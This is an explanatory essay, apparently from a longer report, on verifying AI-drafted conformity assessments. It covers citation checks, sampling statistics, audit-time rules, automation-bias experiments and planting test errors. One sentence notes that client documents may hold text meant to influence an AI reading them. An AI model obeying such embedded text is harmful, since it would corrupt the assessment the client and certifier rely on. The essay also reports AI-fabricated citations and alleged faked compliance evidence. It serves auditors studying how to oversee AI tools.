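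Looking up a reference takes so little expertise that a trainee could do it. Nature (2026) describes how the researcher Guillaume Cabanac found a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation named *Nature* as the journal, though he had never published the work there, and its DOI (the permanent identifier that should lead to a publication) did not lead to the preprint. Reviewers can look up the evidence in an audit file in a similar way if every AI conclusion cites a document number, a version and a page.

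### What the citations leave out

An assessor can test whether a record is true by following a citation to the record and then checking the thing it describes. To test whether the records are complete, she has to start with the things that should have been recorded. She might pick ten instruments from the benches in the valve maker's workshop and look for each one in the calibration register. This can reveal a micrometer that nobody entered in the register, which a check of the AI's citations would miss.

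The AI can also miss evidence that is in the client's files. If the search component that selects passages for the model misses the second sheet of the calibration register, the row still has working links and accurate quotations, and nothing on the page shows that a sheet was missed. The assessor can find it by searching the client's documents independently, perhaps with software, using her own search terms and starting from the requirement instead of the AI's list of sources. With a log of the files the tool opened, she could begin with the unopened ones, which are the most likely to contain evidence it missed.

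She will not find records that the client withheld, however well she searches. The valve maker decides what to upload and may leave out complaints from its angriest customer. Gaps in the records sometimes reveal this. If the numbered complaint reports skip from 41 to 44, she can ask for the missing two. She can also ask people who have no reason to hide the problem, such as the customer or the machinist who reworked the parts. Client documents may also contain text meant to influence an AI that reads them.

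Forged records are harder to detect because they can pass every check she makes at her desk. The best way to verify a suspicious calibration certificate is to ask the laboratory named on it. She should look up the laboratory's contact details independently, in case the forger also faked the ones on the certificate. The certification body owes its client confidentiality, so it may need the valve maker's permission to ask, and a refusal would be worth following up.

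Such confirmation can quickly expose a false claim, as KPMG's report shows. According to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said that the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading. They didn't need to trace the report's footnotes because they knew what AI they used.

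In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American company that sells compliance software, of generating false evidence for certificates under the information security standard ISO 27001 and for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm reports on how a service company protects data. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes the accusations, including the claim that audit firms approved the reports without properly checking them. Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that what critics call pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

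In *Delve*, the original accusation, DeepDelver complains of "no real automation" and describes forms that were already filled in, so the customer only had to click "save". The accusations do not concern an AI system that misread documents. Templates are common in this business, and a company that adopts one does then have a policy. But that policy, like the valve maker's internal audit procedure, is not evidence of what the staff do. If an AI system had read such files, it would have found a well-written document for every requirement.

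Corporate Compliance Insights reports an allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed. A reader with one report might have noticed the bad grammar, but someone had to compare reports from different clients to see the pattern, which an assessor working through one client's rows has no reason to do. A certification body could make that comparison across its own files. IANS Research advises companies that rely on such reports to spot-check the evidence behind them.

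The assessor has to talk to people and watch them work to find out where practice differs from the documents, because comparing documents with each other won't show it. Asking a machinist to show her how he chooses a micrometer tells her more than asking whether he follows the procedure. She talks to him away from his manager, and includes someone from the night shift. Interviews are better for past events, such as the grinding shop audit that never took place. Observation is better for habits, because people often describe what they are supposed to do and believe that they do it. Either method can also show that an alarm was false, when staff do a job properly but have never written it down.

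An older case from Dubai, which involved no AI, shows that an assessment file can describe operations that do not exist. Gulf News' *XPRESS exposé kicks up a storm* describes how two undercover journalists posed as directors of a defunct electrical company and asked an accredited agency for an ISO 9001 certificate. They supplied a trade licence, an email address, a phone number and 4,000 dirhams in cash. In less than 36 hours, they received the certificate and a 13-page report on how the agency's staff had assessed operations at the company's premises. The Dubai Accreditation Centre suspended the agency's accreditation within a week of the story, though officials did not confirm that the story was the reason.

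An AI system or a human reviewer could have matched those 13 pages to the standard clause by clause, but anyone who had gone to the address would have found no operations to assess.

Visits can mislead too, because people take more care when an auditor is watching. A machinist who normally grabs the nearest micrometer will check its calibration sticker first if the auditor is standing beside him. An unannounced visit helps where the contract allows one. Otherwise, she can look for signs hard to arrange the night before, such as thick dust on the reference block operators are supposed to use every morning.

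## Deciding how many conclusions to check

The 20 rows marked "not met" get attention anyway, because an auditor has to write up each nonconformity and the valve maker will contest any that are wrong. An assessor who checks only those 20 can find the two false alarms but none of the 12 missed nonconformities, which are all among the 180 rows marked "met".

Checking only the flagged rows also misleads the certification body about its tool. The body's records will show 20 checks and two errors, both too harsh on the client, so the tool will look slightly strict when it is actually lenient. After 50 audits like this one, the body would have 1,000 checks on file but no evidence about missed nonconformities. To get that evidence, assessors have to check some unflagged rows as well, and the body has to decide how many.

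### What 30 random checks find

Suppose she picks 30 of the 180 "met" rows at random. The chance that all 30 are right is 168/180 × 167/179 × … × 139/151, or about 10%, so she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one missed nonconformity. But 30 rows are only a sixth of the 180, so on average she finds two of the 12 missed nonconformities and leaves the other ten in the table.

A random sample is therefore useful for discovering that the tool makes mistakes, but it is an inefficient way to remove them because she would have to check 135 rows to expect to find nine of the 12.

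If she finds two errors, correcting those two rows is not enough. Two errors in 30 rows suggest an error rate of about 7%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22% (a 95% confidence interval). At 22%, about 40 of the 180 rows would be wrong. She should first look for a shared cause. If both errors come from the second sheet of a spreadsheet, for example, she can check every row that relies on a spreadsheet, which will probably find more errors than another random sample would. If she finds no shared cause, she has to widen the sample, perhaps to all 180 rows.

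Under the UKAS bulletin of June 2025 (clause 5.3.1), a body whose AI outputs fail its own criteria should work out how serious the failure is, including its effect on earlier assessments. Where necessary, it should halt or repeat the work, withhold reports, tell the client and recall what it has already issued. The body has to decide beforehand how many errors in 30 count as a failure, as it does with its acceptance limits in validation.

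### What a clean sample proves

Suppose all 30 checked rows turn out to be right. If the tool were wrong on 10% of its "met" rows, 30 checks would find no errors only about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). Because that is below 5%, the result rules out an error rate of 10% or higher at 95% confidence, though much lower rates remain possible. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of error-free checks, gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 error-free checks, to 2% takes 149, and to 1% takes 299.

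For the valve maker, 10% would mean 18 missed nonconformities, more than the 12 in the table. A clean sample of 30 is therefore compatible with those 12, and about one assessor in ten would draw such a sample.

These figures assume the table has unlimited rows. It has only 180, so each clean check leaves fewer rows that could contain errors, and the true limits are a little tighter. Thirty clean checks rule out 16 or more errors among the 180, and 46 rule out ten or more.

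The figures also assume that the assessor notices every error in the conclusions she checks, which matters more and works in the opposite direction. If she notices only 70% of them, an error rate of nearly 14% is still possible after 30 clean checks, and she needs 85 clean checks instead of 59 to bring that limit down to 5%.

A certification body can pool its samples across clients. If 30 checks at each of ten similar clients find no errors, the 300 checks together put the average error rate below about 1%. But the error rate at one client could be much higher than the average. If the tool made no errors at nine clients but got 10% of the rows wrong at the tenth, where the registers have an unusual layout, the average would be 1%.

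### Errors left after checking

The number of errors that remain after checking is, on average, M(1 − cd). M is the number of errors present, c is the share of rows that the assessor checks at random, and d is her chance of noticing an error in a row she checks. She comes across cM of the errors and notices cdM of them, and the rest stay. For the 12 missed nonconformities, the formula gives these results:

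| "Met" rows checked | Chance of noticing an error | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 |
| 30 of 180 | 100% | 10 |
| 30 of 180 | 70% | 10.6 |
| 90 of 180 | 90% | 6.6 |
| All 180 | 90% | 1.2 |
| All 180 | 70% | 3.6 |
| All 180 | 30% | 8.4 |

Because c and d multiply, checking half the rows well can catch more errors than checking all of them badly. In 12 hours, an assessor could spend four minutes on each of the 180 rows or eight minutes on each of 90. If the assessor notices 30% of the errors in the rows checked at four minutes each and 90% at eight, checking all 180 rows leaves 8.4 errors and checking 90 leaves 6.6. The four-minute checks would leave fewer errors only if they caught more than 45%.

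The formula makes checking look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the assessor never changes a right row to a wrong one and that she is equally likely to notice every error. Suppose six of the 12 errors are visible in a single date, so she always notices them, and the other six require comparing two documents, so she notices 40% of them. She still notices 70% on average, and checking all 180 rows still leaves 3.6 errors, but all of them require comparing two documents.

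Nobody knows M for a live client, but the certification body can estimate it from the tool's sensitivity in validation and the number of nonconformities that auditors normally find at companies of that type.

### Checking where an error would do most harm

A random sample is as likely to include an outdated form as micrometer 14. The body could instead choose rows by how serious the consequences would be if the AI were wrong. Certification bodies already grade whole clients this way to set audit length. IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023) bases its categories on what happens if the client's product fails. High risk means a threat to life or an economic catastrophe, and medium risk means possible injury or illness. Fabricated metal products are an example of medium risk, while load-bearing components are high risk. The body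 would have to draw up its own grades for single requirements.

Suppose 40 of the 180 "met" rows concern measuring instruments, final inspection and the handling of rejected parts, and the assessor checks all 40. If the 12 errors are spread evenly over the table, she will find two or three of them, no more than in 40 random checks, but they will be the ones that could lead to a faulty part in a valve.

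A random sample of the remaining 140 rows, say 20, still needs checking. Otherwise nobody checks them, and a supplier that adjusts its product to please the certification body has no reason to get them right. The grading can also be wrong. The requirement for internal audits looks like paperwork, but at the valve maker nobody had carried out the audit programme for a year.

### Letting the tool's confidence decide

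Checking the rows with the lowest AI confidence scores would be more efficient than checking a random sample if the errors were concentrated there. If eight of the 12 missed nonconformities were among the 30 lowest-scoring rows, 30 checks would find eight errors instead of two. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the assessor would find two, as in a random sample. She could find fewer if the errors tend to have high confidence scores.

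The evidence from real audit verdicts is discouraging. When Negi and colleagues tested models on companies' security policies, the confidence scores only restated the verdict, low for every "does not conform" and high for every "conforms". A rule to check the lowest-scoring rows would have sent assessors only to rows already flagged as nonconforming, which cannot contain a missed nonconformity. Larger models may do better. A certification body can test this on its validation results by counting how many of the known misses fall among the lowest-scoring sixth of the "met" rows. If only about a sixth of the misses do, the scores are useless for choosing which rows to check.

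Some systems instead measure confidence by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. This may detect a requirement that the model interprets inconsistently. But if the search component never passes on the second sheet of the calibration register, the model can answer "met" ten times out of ten even when that sheet shows a nonconformity. Both kinds of score reflect confidence based only on the material the model received, and many nonconformities are missed because the relevant evidence wasn't in that material.

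A stricter version of the method escalates uncertain rows to an assessor and gives a statistical guarantee for the rest. The body takes a large set of "met" rows with known answers and picks a threshold, such as a score of 95. Suppose 300 rows score at least 95 and one of them is wrong. At 95% confidence, the long-run error rate above that threshold is below 1.6%, so the threshold passes if the body has set its limit at 2%. Next it tries 90. If 400 rows score at least 90 and six are wrong, the error rate could be as high as 3%, so that threshold fails and the body stays with 95. The body has to fix the order in advance, strictest first, and stop at the first failure, because if it tried many thresholds and kept the best, that one might have passed by chance.

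The method protects the body from poor confidence scores. If the scores are uninformative, no threshold is likely to pass and every row goes to an assessor, so the body loses time but doesn't miss more nonconformities. The method needs a lot of data, though. Even if the rows above a threshold contain no errors, there must be at least 149 of them to support a limit of 2%. Like the validation cases, those rows should come from many clients.

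The guarantee holds only for new rows that resemble the test rows, so an update to the model or a client in another industry can invalidate it. It is also an average over all clients. If 150 of the valve maker's rows scored above the threshold, a 2% error rate would mean three missed nonconformities that no assessor looks for. An unusual client could have many more.

### Assessing some rows again from scratch

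The body can also use blind re-performance, the method that produced its validation answers, on some rows of a live audit. The back-checks in Gujarat similarly repeated some of the pollution readings. The assessor has to find the evidence herself, so she may well open the sheet that the tool never read, and she can't be influenced by the tool's "met" because she doesn't see it.

UKAS and DAkkS say the standards may call for checking AI results against established procedures as a safeguard, but they don't say how much checking is enough. Rosam recommends validating AI audits by running traditional ones alongside them, which amounts to redoing all of the AI's work. He writes that an accredited certification body put his principles into practice and closed once it had proven them, but he gives no error counts from the trial.

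Re-performing a row takes as long as assessing it without AI, so a body can re-perform only a few per client. The results are most useful when pooled across clients. Ten rows at each of 30 clients make 300, enough to estimate how often the tool is wrong. The body can also measure how well ordinary checks work by comparing these results with the same number of ordinary checks on randomly chosen rows. If re-performance finds 20 errors in 300 rows and ordinary checks find 14 in another 300, assessors who can see the AI conclusion are noticing roughly 70% of the errors. This percentage is the value of d in the formula, which is otherwise a guess. When the assessor and the tool disagree, a third person has to decide which is right, because the assessor can be wrong too.

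The selection methods work well together. For the valve maker, a reasonable plan would cover the 20 flagged rows, the 40 with the most serious consequences and a random 20 of the rest. A reviewer would check ten of the random rows blind. The certification body could also use confidence scores to select a few more rows, once it has shown that the scores predict errors.

### What checking costs

Using AI saves time only if setup and checking together take less time than doing the assessment without it. Suppose an assessor without AI needs ten minutes to judge each of 200 requirements from the client's documents, or 33 hours and 20 minutes in total. With AI, the certification body first spends four hours uploading files, running the tool and chasing missing records. That leaves 29 hours and 20 minutes, so if the assessor checks every conclusion, the checks must average less than 8.8 minutes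 each to save any time.

A careful check can easily take that long. The AI finds a passage for her, but she still has to confirm the requirement, read around the passage and search the files for evidence against the conclusion. Most of the time saved therefore comes from rows she doesn't check.

The next table assumes eight minutes per check and a 90% chance of noticing an error, with or without AI. It also assumes that she confirms all 18 real nonconformities the AI flagged. Working alone, she would miss three of the valve maker's 30 nonconformities.

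| Method | Hours | Nonconformities missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, all 200 requirements | 33.3 | 3 |
| AI, all 200 rows checked | 30.7 | 1.2 |
| AI, flagged rows and 150 others | 26.7 | 3 |
| AI, flagged rows and 90 others | 18.7 | 6.6 |
| AI, flagged rows and 30 others | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| AI, flagged rows only | 6.7 | 12 |

On these invented figures, the body can save about a fifth of the time without missing more nonconformities than before, or save less than three hours and miss fewer. The large savings at the bottom of the table all come with more missed nonconformities. A more sensitive tool would improve every option that uses AI. If it had missed only three of the 30 nonconformities, it would have flagged 29 rows, including the two false alarms. The body could then check just those rows, spend about 7.9 hours and do as well as the assessor alone.

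The result depends heavily on d. If seeing the AI's answer lowers her chance of noticing an error from 90% to 70%, checking all 200 rows leaves 3.6 missed nonconformities. The body would then have paid for a tool that saves less than three hours and causes it to miss slightly more nonconformities than it would without the tool.

### How far AI may shorten an audit

For some certificates, accreditation rules limit how much of the saved time a certification body can cut from the audit. IAF's rules for quality, environmental, and occupational health and safety management systems set a starting audit time based on the number of staff. For a company with 86 to 125 people, the first quality certificate takes seven eight-hour auditor days, which two auditors could split. Surveillance takes about a third of that time each year, and recertification takes about two thirds.

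The body can then adjust the figure but may not cut it by more than 30%, which would leave the valve maker with about five days. The listed reasons for a cut all concern the client, such as a mature management system, a very small site or an existing certificate. The list also includes "high level of automation", but applying this to the body's own software would strain the wording, because the rules tell the body to adjust for factors that apply "to the client to be audited". The list is not exhaustive, so a body could try to argue for AI as a further reason, but it would have to record its justification.

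Other rules prevent some of the obvious ways of avoiding the limit. The certification body can't plan longer working days to reduce their number. The time between the opening and closing meetings should typically be at least 80% of the total, and extra time for planning or writing reports doesn't justify a shorter visit. For companies with several sites, European Accreditation's *Question 37.5 Calculation of audit time* quotes a separate limit from 2018 of 50% per sampled site. This combines the usual 30% with another 20% that also depends on the client, since it is for work that the head office does centrally.

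At the valve maker, the 80% leaves about 11 of the 56 hours for work outside the visit, including planning and the report. Fifty checks of eight minutes each take 6.7 hours, which would just about fit. Checking all 200 rows takes nearly 27 hours, which would fit only if the auditors did much of it on site, where examining documents also counts toward the 80%, or if the certification body added time. An auditor without AI could hardly have spent 33 hours on documents either, which is one reason auditors work from samples. In practice, the tool may save few hours and mainly let the auditors cover requirements they would have skipped.

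Rosam argues that auditing with AI counts as audit time, because the IAF recognises remote auditing techniques and lists AI among the technologies auditors may use. He is right that an assessor's hours of remote work can count towards the total, but it doesn't follow that the tool's work replaces any of her hours. If she spends 40 minutes on five rows and the software fills in 200 rows in seconds, the total is little more than 40 minutes.

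IAF's separate rules on technology are less restrictive. IAF (2025) says that using AI may require additional planning, and leaves any limit on its effect on audit duration to other documents. The audit report must state how far the body used such technology and how effective it was. The client must agree to its use beforehand, and if the client refuses, the body must use other methods. A body therefore can't staff all its audits assuming that AI will do the reading.

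According to UKAS (2026), Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) has reissued both sets of rules under its own name without substantive change. The audit-time rules may still change, since Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025) lists them as under review or revision.

The day counts are only a starting point. When UKAS assesses a certification body, it first checks whether the body worked out the time needed for a "complete and effective audit", as ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires. Schemes can add their own limits. FSSC, which runs a food safety scheme, allows audits of some businesses with fewer than 20 full-time staff to be cut to a minimum of 1.5 days, provided that is enough for an effective audit. The same version of the scheme requires a governance framework for AI in certification, according to FSSC's summary of the changes.

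None of these rules controls how auditors spend the hours. A body could keep all seven days at the valve maker without anyone opening a row marked "met". IAF's day counts also don't apply to product certification, so a body that certifies smoke alarms could use the time AI saves to lower its price, unless its scheme sets its own minimum audit time.

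## How assessors misjudge AI conclusions

An auditor with enough time to check carefully can open the right record and still approve a wrong row. The earlier calculations assumed that she notices 70% or 90% of the errors in the rows she checks. The actual share depends partly on how people respond to machines and to long runs of correct answers. Little of the research on this comes from certification. The experiments closest to certification work involve trainee metal inspectors and financial auditors, and the most striking figures come from medicine.

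### Three kinds of misjudgement

Suppose the valve maker's row on measuring instruments reads "met", although the calibration of micrometer 14 has lapsed. An auditor with automation bias accepts the row because the software has already given an answer. She may never open the second sheet of the register, may see the lapsed date and explain it away, or may look at the date without taking it in. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, cites earlier experiments suggesting that people follow wrong advice from a machine for any of these three reasons.

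Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from software. For example, an AI system correctly reports that nobody carried out a company's internal audits, but a manager replies that the software has misunderstood the company. The auditor drops the finding, though she would have pursued it if a colleague had raised it.

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of what one is looking for when it is rare. It doesn't depend on trust in software. People who search luggage X-rays for weapons are prone to it too, because after hundreds of harmless bags they expect the next one to be harmless and stop looking sooner.

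Errors from automation bias and algorithm aversion can add up. If an auditor accepts a wrong "met" because of the first and rejects a correct "not met" because of the second, her report omits two nonconformities.

### Inspectors checking an automated aid

Bertović studied 70 trainees in non-destructive testing, which is itself a form of conformity assessment. She gave them seven images of a weld, made by measuring how flaws disturb electric currents in the metal, and a list of flaws and their sizes, supposedly compiled by an automated aid. She had prepared the list herself and planted seven errors in it: three missing flaws, two wrong sizes and two flaws that didn't exist. The trainees had to check the list against the images, and could zoom in and take measurements.

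The 68 trainees in the analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, and all of them accepted at least one. Screen recordings of 44 trainees show part of the reason. Those who overlooked two or three of the missing flaws zoomed in much less often than those who overlooked one or none (Cohen's d = 1.56, in standard deviations; 0.8 counts as large).

About 71% of the trainees also made at least one correct size wrong. The aid's list contained 91% of the flaws and gave the right size for 94% of those. After the trainees had finished, detection had risen to 94% but correct sizing had fallen to 86%. Bertović thinks some of them may have misunderstood the task. Even so, the formula for errors left after checking assumes that an assessor never makes a correct row wrong, which was false for most of these trainees.

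Bertović had no comparison group working without the aid, so she could not separate the aid's influence from the difficulty of the images. The trainees had never evaluated such data and had practised for half an hour, so experienced assessors would probably do better. The study is still relevant to certification because it shows that people in an inspection trade can let through errors visible on their screens, even when their only task is to find them.

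In another experiment, Bertović had participants check a human inspector's list of findings, and told some of them that the inspector had years of experience. Those participants didn't defer to him, although she had expected them to. On average, participants found more flaws and raised fewer false alarms than were on the list. The list contained 13 errors, four more than Bertović had intended, and most participants rated their own work above the inspector's. People may well check harder when they can see that the work is poor, but a good AI tool gives them no such signal.

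### Auditors who discount the software

Financial auditors have shown the opposite tendency, to discount evidence from AI. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gave auditors a case in which their own firm's evidence contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when that evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist.

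*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the study, describes an experiment with 170 senior associates from the four largest accounting firms, who had four years' experience on average. The fictional client was a bank whose reserve for bad loans seemed too small, which would overstate its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors read that their firm's valuation specialists had produced the evidence against the bank's estimate, and others read that an AI system called Amadeus had produced it. The experiment also varied how the bank reached its estimate. In one version it applied market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on its loan officers' judgement.

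When the bank's method was uniform, auditors proposed an average correction of 19.81 (presumably in millions of dollars) with the human specialist and 11.20 with the AI system. When the bank relied on its loan officers, the averages were 22.13 and 19.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So auditors discounted the AI system mainly when the bank's method was uniform.

The statistical support for this pattern depends on excluding 29 auditors who gave wrong answers about who had produced the evidence or how the bank made its estimate. With them included, the interaction between the two factors was no longer significant, even on a one-tailed test. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and auditors who now use chatbots every day may respond differently.

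In certification, an auditor with a row marked "not met" often faces a client who disagrees and has a tidy procedure to show her. If the result carries over, she would withdraw an AI finding more readily than a colleague's after seeing the valve maker's well-written internal audit programme. A certification body can check this in its own records by comparing how often auditors withdraw correct findings from the tool and from people.

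In *Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025), Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues argued that one reason for the aversion is that experienced auditors who feel weak in digital skills defend themselves by playing down advice that relies on AI. They tested this in two experiments with auditors from large firms in the Netherlands. According to Moone (2026), in *Study*, some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest, and then all of them worked on an audit case with advice from a specialist. Those who had written about a weakness discounted good AI-supported advice more heavily. In the second experiment, a further group wrote about their commute, as a neutral comparison. Auditors whose confidence had not been boosted by writing about their strongest skill also thought less of specialists who relied more on AI, and of the advice those specialists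 gave.

Mistakes probably make the aversion worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that people penalise an algorithm's errors more than a human's. In their experiment, a good but imperfect record increased reliance on an algorithm less than on a human adviser, especially for financial reporting decisions. An auditor who finds the two false alarms among the valve maker's 20 flagged rows might therefore start to doubt the other 18. It would help her to know from validation that about nine in ten flags are right at similar clients.

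How a firm describes its tool also matters. Ulla and Commerford found in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* that reliance depends jointly on how uncertain an estimate is and whether the algorithm can adapt. Gies Business (2025) concludes from this that firms should be open about whether their tools can adapt. A certification body that has frozen its model should not let auditors believe the model learns from their corrections.

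In these experiments, auditors weighed advice about a number. Correcting 200 drafted findings is a different task, and text from a language model may persuade people in ways that a number does not.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published the best-known experiment on wrong AI suggestions in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each one. They believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of X-rays that the radiologists rated correctly:

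| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference only when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time. A wrong rating may be only one step off on the scale, so it doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

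A false all-clear is closer to the valve maker's problem, because it corresponds to a row wrongly marked "met". According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave a false all-clear. Gaze measurements showed that they also looked at these cases less. This result probably applies best to the X-rays of valve castings, where an inspector also searches an image for something the software failed to mark.

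Document checks are more like diagnosis from a written case. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured how far doctors accept wrong advice from a language model. The 44 doctors in the trial worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). They were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the model and that those exposed to the flawed advice had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning. Like these doctors, an auditor with a plausible sentence of AI reasoning in front of her can choose not to rely on it, and can open the register instead.

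*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice increased the chance of a right decision tenfold. That figure must refer to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. If so, an auditor is most likely to defer on rows that require comparing two documents, where the tool's errors are also hardest to see.

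Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes written by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's text. But the comparison didn't look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it shows little about whether the doctors would have noticed its errors.

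Auditors also have an advantage over the participants in most of these experiments, who received a complete case and had to answer from it. An auditor can ask for another record or walk over to the workbench, but she loses this advantage if she sees the AI's conclusion of "met" and decides she doesn't need to.

### Why errors get harder to notice as tools improve

Suppose the supplier improves the valve maker's tool so that it finds 27 of the 30 nonconformities instead of 18, with the same two false alarms. The table now has 171 rows marked "met", and three of them are wrong, which is one in 57, compared with one in 15 before the improvement.

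| | Old tool | Improved tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rows marked "met" | 180 | 171 |
| Wrong "met" rows | 12 | 3 |
| Left after checking all, if the assessor notices 90% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Left after checking all, if she notices 60% | 4.8 | 1.2 |

If a better tool makes errors so rare that the assessor's chance of noticing one falls from 90% to 60%, 1.2 missed nonconformities remain with either tool, and the certification body gains nothing from the better one. It would still benefit if the chance fell by less. The 60% is hypothetical, but a body that assumes the assessor's chance of noticing an error stays the same will overestimate how much a better tool improves the reliability of its certificates.

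One reason for the fall is that she sees fewer errors. A random sample of 30 "met" rows had a 10% chance of containing no errors with the old tool, and has a 56% chance with the improved one. She could go through several audits without finding an error, and each one would make her a little more likely to think that looking closely is a waste of time.

The other reason is easier to defend. Suppose 40% of wrong rows contain a slight oddity, such as a date in an unusual format, and so do 4% of right ones. With the old tool, an odd row has about a 42% chance of being wrong (4.8 odd rows are wrong and 6.7 are right). With the improved tool, the chance is about 15%. An assessor who has learned from experience how often an oddity matters will let more odd rows pass, and each time she will probably be right. But missing an uncalibrated micrometer is much worse than spending five minutes on a false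 lead, so she should still check odd rows when the chance of an error is 15%.

Metal inspectors have long had to look for rare flaws. Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues, in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, describe the work as tedious and repetitive because most parts contain no flaws. Experiments rarely recreate these conditions. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and Bertović notes a similar criticism of earlier research on radiologists, which used far more cancers than occur in practice. Detection rates measured with so many errors probably overestimate how often assessors would catch a good tool's errors in live work.

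### Remedies with and without evidence

The simplest remedy is a line at the top of the valve maker's table saying that AI can make mistakes, but it would probably do little. Bertović told half of her trainees that the aid's results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were "not always correct". Afterwards both halves rated the aid about equally, so they had apparently judged it by their own experience.

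Accreditation bodies expect training against over-reliance. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but flawed advice still lowered their scores, so general training is not enough. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse, because all the participants had the training. Practice on errors that the certification body's own tool has made might work better, because assessors would learn where to look.

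Experience does not reliably prevent these errors either. It helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but Bertović cites a study in which more experienced professional pilots were less likely to notice problems the automation had failed to report.

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues tested a remedy for algorithm aversion and found that auditors who wrote about their strongest skill before the task relied more on AI-supported advice. The advice in the study was good, so a certification body would still need to know whether the exercise also makes auditors accept more bad advice.

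Showing assessors the AI's explanations does not reliably reduce automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that Dratsch recommends showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable. His experiment tested none of these. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a randomised trial, starting in January 2026, that gives doctors both the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, so it cannot separate their effects. In certification, such colours would be dangerous unless the scores behind them predicted errors, because an assessor might check a wrong row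 less carefully if it were marked green. The models' scores in Negi and colleagues' tests did not predict errors.

In research that Bertović cites, holding people accountable changed how students worked with automation but had no such effect on professional pilots, perhaps because the pilots already felt responsible. Assessors may respond like the pilots. Requiring written reasons could still help if assessors have to record something that isn't in the AI's text, such as "second sheet, micrometer 14, due 3 March". A note that says "Agreed with AI", or a paragraph written by a chatbot, doesn't show that the assessor checked the evidence.

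The most direct way to counter automation bias is for assessors to make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Bertović recommends that a second inspector know nothing of the first one's findings or decisions. She bases this on research into group work, and her own experiments did not test it. She also cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find anything a previous inspector had missed, an expectation that gives a checker little reason to search.

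Redoing the whole assessment for every requirement would take too long, but software could show the assessor the requirement and the cited evidence while hiding the AI's verdict until she has recorded her own. This takes little more time than an ordinary check, but it doesn't help with evidence the AI never found.

There is even less evidence for limiting workload or rotating staff. In Bertović's study, trainees who zoomed in less accepted more errors, so it makes sense to protect the time assessors have to look. A certification body could cap the number of rows an assessor checks in a session, or alternate checking with interviews and shop-floor visits, but nobody can derive the right cap from the experiments. Rotating assessors between clients has a different aim. Gujarat's old audit rules required it after three years, and the reports were still unreliable.

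### Planting known errors

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, record whether the screener notices them, and then reveal that they were fake. A certification body could test assessors the same way by changing a few rows that the AI tool has correctly marked "not met" to "met" and attaching plausible reasons. Once the assessor has finished, the software would reveal the planted rows and restore the originals before the file goes to review. Someone should confirm that it has restored all of them, because any planted row left in the file would hide a nonconformity that the tool had found.

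Planting known errors in AI-generated assessments lets a certification body estimate how many errors its assessors notice. If they find 70 of 100 planted errors, the rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 79%. For an individual who finds seven of ten, the interval runs from 35% to 93%, so ten errors is too small a sample for ranking staff.

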